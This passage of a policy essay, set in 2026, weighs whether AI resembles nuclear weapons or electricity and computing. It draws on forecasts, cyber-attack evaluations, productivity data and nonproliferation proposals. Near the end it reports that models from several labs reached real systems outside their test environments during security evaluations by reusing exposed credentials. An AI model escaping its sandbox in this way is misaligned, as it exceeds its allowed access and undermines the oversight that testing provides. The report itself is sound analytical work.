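| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over all the questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, and their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For example, they predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

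Underestimating AI progress mainly affects estimates of whether advanced AI will arrive, rather than whether it would cause a disaster once it did. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk was 0.225% overall and 1% if general AI arrived by 2070. Someone who held both views could give general AI at most a 22% chance of arriving by then, since a higher chance would by itself contribute more than 0.225%. This limit is rough because the two medians may come from different people. If that person became certain that general AI would arrive by 2070, their extinction estimate should rise to 1%, which is more than four times as high but still only a sixth of the experts' figure under the same assumption.

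The sceptics in the 2023 study have even less reason to change their estimates on these grounds, because they already thought there was a 90% chance of very capable AI by 2100. One said their estimate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.12% if an AI system wrote and deployed better AI software without asking permission. But people don't always predict their own reactions well. Concerned participants mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several changed them when governments began to act.

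Faster progress could also raise the second probability, the chance of disaster once advanced AI exists, by leaving less time for safety research and regulation. A forecaster whose low estimate depends on society having decades to adapt should therefore raise it by more. But the benchmark results do not show that society will adapt too slowly, since they measure what AI can do, not how organizations use it. They also don't show that the experts were right about extinction. The institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on questions whose answers are known and their estimates of long-run risk from AI or the other threats. Someone who was wrong about mathematics benchmarks may still be right about the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity.

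### Expert estimates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger panel, which began with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked them how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe of the same size. They put the probability at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

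The AI experts of 2022 had given 0.35% and 5%. The new forecast for 2030 implies a higher risk per year than the old one, because it covers only about half as many years. The fall from 5% to 2% may reflect whom the institute asked more than experts becoming less worried over four years of unexpectedly rapid progress. The tournament's 30 AI experts included some who study threats to humanity for a living, while the new panel includes many economists and policy specialists.

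## Which comparison fits AI's record so far?

AI's record up to December 2026 resembles that of electricity and computing more than that of nuclear weapons in most respects. More than a billion people use AI, nearly all of them harmlessly, and its effect on productivity is still small. But in a matter of months, AI systems have become much better at breaking into computer networks, and it is unclear whether defenders can keep up. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is almost no help in choosing between the two comparisons.

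The comparisons lead to different expectations on at least five points.

| Observation | If AI is like nuclear weapons | If AI is like electricity and computing |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Comes in one step, with the first working weapon | Grows by degrees as performance improves |
| Who has the capability | A few governments | Many companies and much of the public |
| Time from invention to large effects | A few years | Decades |
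| Share of use that is harmful | Nearly all, though use is very rare | Very small |
| Attack and defence | Defenders can deter attacks but not stop them | Defenders mostly catch up after some early losses |

None of these observations measures tail risk directly, though the contest between attackers and defenders comes closest.

### Does strategic value come in one step?

Horowitz and Kahn argued that a single crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner, while the value of AI rises gradually. Hacking is a good area to test this in because outsiders have closely measured AI's progress there.

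On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable at hacking that the company did not offer it to the public. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, it instead gave access to a few major technology companies so that they could secure their own software. Anthropic called this programme Project Glasswing. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

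The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it combined about fifteen tests into a single index. Most of them tested the ability to build an exploit, which is a way of taking advantage of a software flaw once a hacker has found it. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

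Seven months is a big jump for one model, but the trend would probably have reached the same level around the end of the year. The first atomic bomb was a different kind of leap. President Truman announced that it had more than 2,000 times the blast power of the largest bomb previously used.

Gradual improvement can still produce a sudden change in what an attacker can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, built a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network and divided it into 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Although the average rose by only six steps, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

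Multiplying probabilities across many steps helps explain this. Suppose an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed, and a model has the same independent chance of success at each.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 99% turns an attack that almost always fails into one that usually works. The blogger thezvi describes Mythos Preview in similar terms in *Claude Mythos #3*. He thinks it was roughly on trend given its larger size, but crossed a threshold at which AI's hacking skills became frightening.

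AISI's next test produced an even sharper contrast. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for an invented company that does sensitive research. The network had stronger security than the earlier one, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

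| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

As well as using known techniques, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

The test conditions were easier than a real attack in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes most fully. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. No security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users. A setup error also gave the models more access than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker had already got a foothold. The test therefore can't show whether a model could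 break in from outside, avoid detection or do lasting damage. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can probably do more. It adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the gap between the models may be smaller than it looks in the table.

OpenAI has given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model can earn this rating by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its own results support the rating.

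On balance, AI's value has grown gradually so far. AI has crossed thresholds on particular tasks, but a rival has usually crossed them soon afterwards, and owning the best model has not yet given any company or state the kind of protection that a single nuclear bomb gives. This record can't show whether superintelligence would be different.

### How many actors have the capability?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb. AI is much more widely available, but not all users have the same capability. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, and those companies decide what users may do with them. OpenAI, for example, reserves the less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security specialists.

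Those companies have not kept their leads for long. Within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, AISI found that GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. However, Epoch AI later concluded, partly from newer and harder tests, that Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits. AISI also thinks hacking ability increasingly comes from general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, any company that builds a good enough general model will also have one that is good at hacking, whereas no country has acquired a nuclear weapon as a by-product of making its industry more efficient.

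Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread the capability further. In 2025 tests of hacking, they trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months. AISI has since found that the gap has narrowed, but cautions that this does not show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If, as an illustration, they lagged each leading model by eight months, anyone could download the equivalent of Mythos Preview around the end of 2026 and the equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra by the summer of 2027. The gap might be much longer if the recent jumps depended on computing power that open-weight developers don't have.

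Here AI's record clearly fits computing better than nuclear weapons. That isn't necessarily good news, because the total risk from a dangerous capability grows with the number of people who have it.

### How quickly do large effects follow?

AI has spread quickly but has changed the economy slowly so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the US Federal Reserve, finds that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI very little or not at all. The economists think AI has had only a small effect on overall productivity, and that productivity growth picked up recently for reasons that probably predate generative AI.

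Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, holds a similar view. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". American spending on data centres and the equipment in them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. He estimates that the boom in this spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. That increase comes from building data centres, not from using AI.

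The official statistics are consistent with this. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It grew faster in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6% according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly growth rates are erratic.

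The yearly figure equals the 2.1% average Furman calculated for the whole period since late 2019, so it shows no acceleration since ChatGPT appeared. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (roughly, "Has AI really raised productivity?"; Feng, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Furman thought AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period. At 2.1% a year, productivity would have grown by about 14%, so AI would account for around one thirtieth of the growth. Furman guessed that 10% of firms had found how to make large gains from AI, while some others had become less productive because they were paying people to experiment with it. He expects more firms to succeed in time.

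AI's small effects on productivity so far are much like those of early electricity, which had barely changed American factories seventeen years after Edison opened his first power station. Only four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT. But these small effects are poor evidence against the comparison with nuclear weapons, which didn't raise productivity either. They are mainly evidence against predictions that AI would transform the economy almost at once.

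In computer security, the effects have arrived much faster. AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, based on how long human experts need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raises the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Newer models have exceeded even the faster trend.

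Effects outside the laboratory appeared within weeks. Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws recorded by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. Spending probably explains part of this increase. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for the search.

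How quickly AI changes things depends on the effect being measured. Productivity is changing at roughly the pace of electrification, while hacking has advanced faster than nuclear physics did in the seven years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb.

### How much of its use does harm?

Nobody has a reliable count of harmful uses of AI, but they must be a very small share of what more than a billion people do with it. Records of software flaws give a partial picture of the harm. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

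A steady share is less reassuring when the total number of flaws is growing. If attackers exploited 1.4% of fewer than 50,000 flaws in 2025 and 1.4% of 100,000 in 2026, the number they exploited rose from under 700 to about 1,400. The figure for 2026 could also rise further, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in the autumn. But if AI had given attackers a decisive advantage, we might have expected the share to rise as well, and it has not yet.

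These figures also leave out the severity of attacks. A single exploited flaw might affect one small business or thousands of hospitals.

Military use is harder to judge by this standard, because armed forces intend to do harm. In the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

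It is not yet clear whether AI caused that mistake. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

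Whatever the inquiry finds, this use of AI looks more like the military use of electricity than the bombing of Hiroshima. The munitions were conventional, and AI helped people choose targets faster. This fits Ding and Dafoe's expectation that AI's military effects would be greatest in areas such as intelligence and decision support. The case also makes their date of around the 2050s for AI's full military effects look rather late, though one system in one war is far from a complete transformation.

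AI's share of harmful use therefore resembles that of electricity and computing. But even a tiny share could be disastrous if a single misuse could kill millions.

### Could AI help someone cause a pandemic?

Biology is where a single misuse might do that much damage, but there is less public evidence on it than on hacking. Much of that evidence comes from 2025, so it concerns models far weaker than today's.

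By 2025, AI had outscored specialists on written questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

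Someone can know the answers and still be unable to do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a set of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the other group.

Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

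The trial supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that a biological attacker needs practical skill as well as information. It is weak evidence about 2026, because the models that solved Zero Energy can plan, experiment and correct their mistakes over many hours. Those abilities may help less in a laboratory, where a culture may take days to respond to a mistake, than on a computer network, which responds within seconds. AI also cannot yet handle the equipment for an amateur at home. The lack of a pandemic caused by AI-assisted attackers is little evidence either way, because pandemics are so rare that we would expect this even if the danger were growing. Biology therefore doesn't clearly favour either comparison yet.

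### Can defenders keep up?

AI has helped defenders. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that leading models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. AISI used a range of models to examine a version of its own research platform for two weeks. The models found several real problems, which AISI's staff then fixed. One of them would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

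The gains are smaller where people have already searched thoroughly. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This is encouraging because it suggests defenders can eventually run out of easy flaws to fix.

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it, and attackers can exploit the flaw before then. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A hospital that lets an AI agent change its network risks breaking equipment that patients depend on, whereas an attacker usually doesn't care what breaks.

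In September the NCSC had seen record numbers of fixes but no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November its chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly found flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

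Those attacks exploited no new weaknesses. The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, which made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This may explain why AI-assisted attacks rose while the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at 1.4%, since reusing an old weakness doesn't raise that share.

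Slow diffusion gives people time to notice many kinds of harm, but here it puts defenders at a disadvantage. The organisations that are slow to adapt to AI are the same ones that have to install fixes, replace old systems and learn to use AI in their own defence, while a small criminal group can change its methods in a week.

The NCSC described the Zero Energy result as *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (2026). Attackers don't yet have unrestricted use of the models that produced it, so the attacks of autumn 2026 are probably a poor guide to what defenders will face once open-weight models match them.

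Companies also have to contain the models themselves. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their test environments during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. Neither comparison would have led a forecaster to expect this, because warheads and electric motors do not act on their own.

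So far, AI's record is closer to that of computing, where early losses were followed by repairs, than to that of nuclear weapons, where no defence can reliably stop a large attack. This judgement is less certain than those about who uses AI and how it has affected productivity, because several of the trends behind it are only months old and the most recent ones favour attackers.

### Four years without a catastrophe

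The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is extremely weak evidence that AI is like electricity, because nuclear weapons have not caused a catastrophe in 81 years either. People sometimes cite it as evidence. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, for example, some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good on many tests and that its launch had not led to disaster.

Suppose a forecaster thinks each comparison is equally likely to be right. If AI is like electricity, she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01% a year. If it is like nuclear weapons, she is unsure what rate to use, so she tries three. The last column shows how confident she should be in the nuclear comparison after the four quiet years since ChatGPT appeared. (All of the rates are invented, though 0.1% is close to what nuclear experts estimate for nuclear weapons.)

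| Yearly risk if AI is like nuclear weapons | Chance of four quiet years | Confidence in the nuclear comparison afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 49.9% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 49.0% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 39.6% |

Only the 10% rate makes a noticeable difference, and few people who worry about AI expected a rate that high for these years. Even the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Both they and the superforecasters expected no catastrophe through 2026, so the lack of one shouldn't change either group's views much.

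Even the small changes in the table are too large, because they were calculated as if all four years were equally good tests. Like the few bombs of 1946, the chatbots of 2022 could not have killed a tenth of humanity however badly people used them. If the danger comes only from systems as capable as those of late 2026, the relevant record is a few months long.

Years without a catastrophe would only slowly show which comparison fits better. If the yearly risk were 1% under the nuclear comparison and 0.01% under the general-purpose technology comparison, and both rates stayed constant, the forecaster would need about 220 years without a catastrophe to lower her confidence in the nuclear comparison from 50% to 10%. Tests of what AI systems can do, and records of how well defenders cope with those systems, will give her useful evidence much sooner.

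## What does each comparison recommend, and what does a wrong choice cost?

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons mostly want to limit who can have the most dangerous systems, while people who compare it to electricity and computing mostly want to spread its benefits and strengthen society's defences. Restriction can be the better choice even if AI probably isn't like a nuclear weapon, because a catastrophe would do far more harm than some needless rules. But this is true only if the restriction works, and each nuclear-style policy works only if AI resembles fissile material or warheads in a particular way.

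### Chips and model weights

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check data centres against these records, with help from tamper-evident cameras and satellite images. Chips could also shut down if someone had smuggled them abroad, because a chip can tell which country it is in by timing signals from several known places.

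The aim is to keep terrorists and small hostile states from getting large numbers of chips. This works only if computing power limits what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material limits a bomb's yield. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's benchmark scores and the computing power used for it.

But a capable model may need less computing power than officials expect. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that training most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations each, and often far fewer. A group with a modest stock of chips might therefore build a more capable model than a rule modeled on uranium controls would allow for. Chips would still limit how many copies of a model the group could run, which matters more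 for an attack that needs thousands of AI agents than for one that needs a single good recipe.

Chip controls also come too late for a model that already exists. Anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it and remove its safeguards. Hendrycks and his co-authors want security strong enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but they think keeping out a superpower's spies is implausible. One reason is that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and removing them would send that talent abroad.

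Chips are more like uranium than weights are, because anyone can copy weights. One company's security also achieves little once another company releases an equally good model. In September 2026, for example, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public only five months earlier.

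### What would an agency inspect?

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime, with the IAEA at its centre, as an export cartel that lets some countries have nuclear material for energy and denies it to others that want weapons. Such a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by O'Keefe that Hatz reviews, would use chips as that input. Member countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and withhold essential inputs from countries that stayed out. The proposal has a political weakness as well as a technical one, since a club of advanced states could leave the rest of the world further behind.

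An agency also needs something to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although a treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but no instrument yet measures a model's danger in a way that all experts would accept. An AI agency would therefore find it easier to check how much computing a country does than whether the resulting models are dangerous.

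The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, still argues for an arms control agreement between the United States and China, which he thinks would also ease the race between American companies. In June 2026 he saw little sign of such an agreement. Nuclear arms control had also weakened by then, since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, had expired in February.

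### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect deterrence rather than a treaty to restrain the great powers. They think states will deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that seems likely to dominate or endanger other states. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared attack because the other could still destroy it afterward.

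A state would escalate from spying on a rival's project to secretly corrupting its training runs, and then to open cyberattacks on its cooling or power systems. Missile strikes on the data centre would be close to the last resort. A government that expected its project to fail would have little reason to rush it, and the standoff would give both sides time to agree on inspections. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend building data centres far from cities and making each side's thresholds clear in advance, so that a limited attack doesn't grow into a war.

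The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but a state sabotaging a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds, so it must notice the project early and know where to strike. Huge data centres make this easier, because satellites can see them and burying one could take three to five times as long as building it above ground. A small, efficient project would be much harder to find.

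False alarms are a danger as well. Suppose the threat of sabotage lowers the yearly chance of a disastrous race from 1% to 0.4%, but adds a 0.3% chance that mistaken sabotage starts an equally disastrous war. The total falls to 0.7%, so the policy helps. If the chance of such a war were 0.6%, the policy would achieve nothing. (These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones.)

### Sector rules, wide access and stronger defences

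Horowitz and Kahn would rather work through existing bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. A drug designed by AI would have to pass the same trials as any other drug, and an AI system in a cockpit would have to satisfy the aviation authorities. The White House took a similar position in March 2026, when it asked Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry standards rather than create a new federal body to regulate AI.

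Ferguson describes how such arrangements have worked in other industries. In the 1890s a private company, Underwriters Laboratories, began certifying products as safe, and its standards became practically compulsory once insurers, retailers and building codes adopted them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined an industry safety institute. He quotes Andy Hall, who says these systems need independent experts, a penalty for staying out, broad participation, and an outside authority such as a regulator or a court. The United States has no comparable system for AI, and its federal centre for AI standards has a budget of $10 million.

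Sector rules suit harms within one sector better than they suit a general model. Releasing one such model could help one person attack a power grid and another make a pathogen, and no single regulator would be responsible for both.

Supporters of the general-purpose comparison therefore also recommend resilience. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan propose AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for experts who report software flaws. Against biological attacks, they want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments to track dangerous materials. These measures work whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. Narayanan also advises governments to promote the diffusion of AI rather than innovation in it.

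### A single chokepoint

Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on keeping one thing scarce. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls could fail all at once, and a country that had neglected its other defences would face many new attackers. They estimate that nonproliferation can provide at most a few months' delay, and the Zhipu model fits that estimate.

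They also argue that restrictions would have to keep growing. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to control open-weight models and perhaps license every release, which would give officials power over what people may publish and research. They point to the American government's earlier attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Concentrated control also creates a single point of failure, because one bad decision by the few people in charge can affect everybody.

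The main objection to relying on resilience is that it fails if even one disaster leaves nobody to recover. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that if AI systems begin to improve themselves without people, there may be "only one chance to get this right". They also think attackers have a strong advantage in biology, because an attacker needs only one gap that defenders have left open.

Some arithmetic shows why a society might want both policies. Suppose 20 groups try to cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past society's defences. (The numbers are invented.)

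| Policy | Attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 1% | 18% |
| Restriction | 5 | 1% | 5% |
| Stronger defences | 20 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Both | 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

In practice, restriction and resilience may compete for attention. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that an American president can impose restrictions on AI companies almost alone, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Governments may therefore choose restriction because it is easier, and then think they have dealt with the problem.

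### The cost of being wrong

A government has to choose a policy before it knows which comparison is right, so it should consider how much harm each mistake would do. Each entry in the table below is the extra loss from a policy, in arbitrary units, compared with the best policy for that world.

| | AI is weapon-like | AI is not weapon-like |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0 | 1 |
| Do not restrict | 20 | 0 |

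Needless restriction causes a loss of 1 unit, for example in medical research. If AI is weapon-like, restriction saves 20 units after subtracting the losses it causes. If *p* is the chance that AI is weapon-like, restricting has an expected loss of 1 − *p* and not restricting has an expected loss of 20*p*. Restriction is better when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so when *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%.

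This *p* differs from the chance of a catastrophe, because a weapon-like technology may never cause one, as nuclear weapons so far have not. The 20 units are an average that already includes the cases where no catastrophe happens.

The threshold is the cost of needless restriction divided by the sum of that cost and the net saving, so it varies a good deal with those two figures.

| Cost of needless restriction | Net saving if AI is weapon-like | Restrict if *p* is above |
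|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 17% |
| 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 5 | 20 | 20% |

How well the restriction works matters just as much. A net saving of 20 means it prevents 21 units of harm and causes 1. If it prevented only half as much harm, the threshold would rise to about 10%. If it prevented a tenth as much, perhaps because open-weight models caught up within months, the threshold would be 48%. And if Narayanan is right that nonproliferation makes catastrophic risks worse, no value of *p* would justify the restriction.

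The table also treats the kind of world as already settled. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers and governments act, and rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed. A fuller calculation would therefore let each policy change *p* as well as the losses.

### When a small probability justifies anything

The same formula can produce absurd results. If someone values the survival of humanity at a million units, restriction is worthwhile once *p* exceeds one in a million. No forecaster can tell whether the chance that AI is weapon-like in this sense is one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion, so the policy would rest on a number nobody can check. The formula would justify almost any restriction on AI, and restrictions on many other technologies too.

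Opponents of restriction can use the same trick. Suppose restriction has a 1% chance of leading to permanent tyranny, a loss of 1,000 units. This adds 10 units to the expected loss from restriction in both worlds and raises the threshold from 5% to 52%. The 1% is no better supported than the figure for *p*, but it reverses the decision for anyone who thought AI had a 30% chance of being weapon-like.

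Kapoor and Narayanan would handle this with a principle rather than a calculation. They think a measure needs stronger justification the more it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. This principle would prevent the worst abuses, but a government can't use it to decide how much risk to accept when waiting for proof might be fatal.

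The loss table is still useful when every plausible value of *p* leads to the same choice. For example, someone who puts *p* between 10% and 50%, and accepts the original losses, should favour restriction. But someone with a range of 0.1% to 20% can't use the table to decide, and should look for less burdensome measures or better evidence.

### Measures worth having either way

Some measures make sense whatever *p* is, because they would be worth taking even if AI were no more dangerous than earlier software.

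| Measure | Benefit if AI is weapon-like | Benefit if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Stops some attackers who used AI to design a pathogen | Stops some attackers who didn't use AI |
| Testing and repairing hospital and power-grid software | Makes the largest cyberattacks harder | Prevents ordinary crime and breakdowns |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Keeps dangerous models from terrorists | Protects trade secrets |
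| Independent audits and protection for safety researchers | Gives earlier warning of dangerous abilities | Exposes ordinary faults |

Hendrycks and his co-authors support screening DNA orders, as do Kapoor and Narayanan, who also list transparency and audits among the measures that both camps favour. In May 2026 the pair complained that the federal government had still taken no concrete action on them. In June President Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary government review 30 days before release. Such reviews could give defenders time to prepare, and little is lost if a model proves harmless.

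Reducing uncertainty can also be worth a lot, and Narayanan and Kapoor made it one of their main goals for policy in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. With the original losses and a *p* of 10%, a government should restrict, and its expected loss is 0.9 units. Learning for certain which comparison was right would eliminate that loss, so the knowledge would be worth almost as much as avoiding a needless restriction. But the government would have to learn this before anyone took an irreversible step.

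### Chinese models in American companies

The argument over restriction and access became practical on 20 November 2026, when the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb uses such models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one could take six months.

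The chairmen compare Chinese AI models to telecoms equipment from China's Huawei, rather than to uranium or electricity. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that AI models will be harder to remove, since companies can adapt and rename them and build them into other products. They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

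That would reduce dependence on China and the danger of hidden flaws in important systems. It would do almost nothing about misuse, because criminals could still download a model that the rule stops Airbnb from using. As an example of misuse, the chairmen cite South Korea, where someone broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, reportedly with a free Chinese hacking tool and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

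Their main alternative is for American developers to offer competitive open-weight models. This is closer to the general-purpose comparison, because it spreads capable AI more widely. If the worry is that terrorists will misuse a model, an American one is as impossible to recall as a Chinese one. The recommendations are consistent if the aim is to limit Chinese influence, but they would not work as a nonproliferation policy.

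Restriction would also raise costs. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) predicted that American companies and consumers would pay more, and called the investigation politically driven. Global Times is Chinese state media and has an obvious interest in the matter, but the chairmen accept that no American open-weight model yet offers the same price and performance.

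### Limits on how capable AI may become

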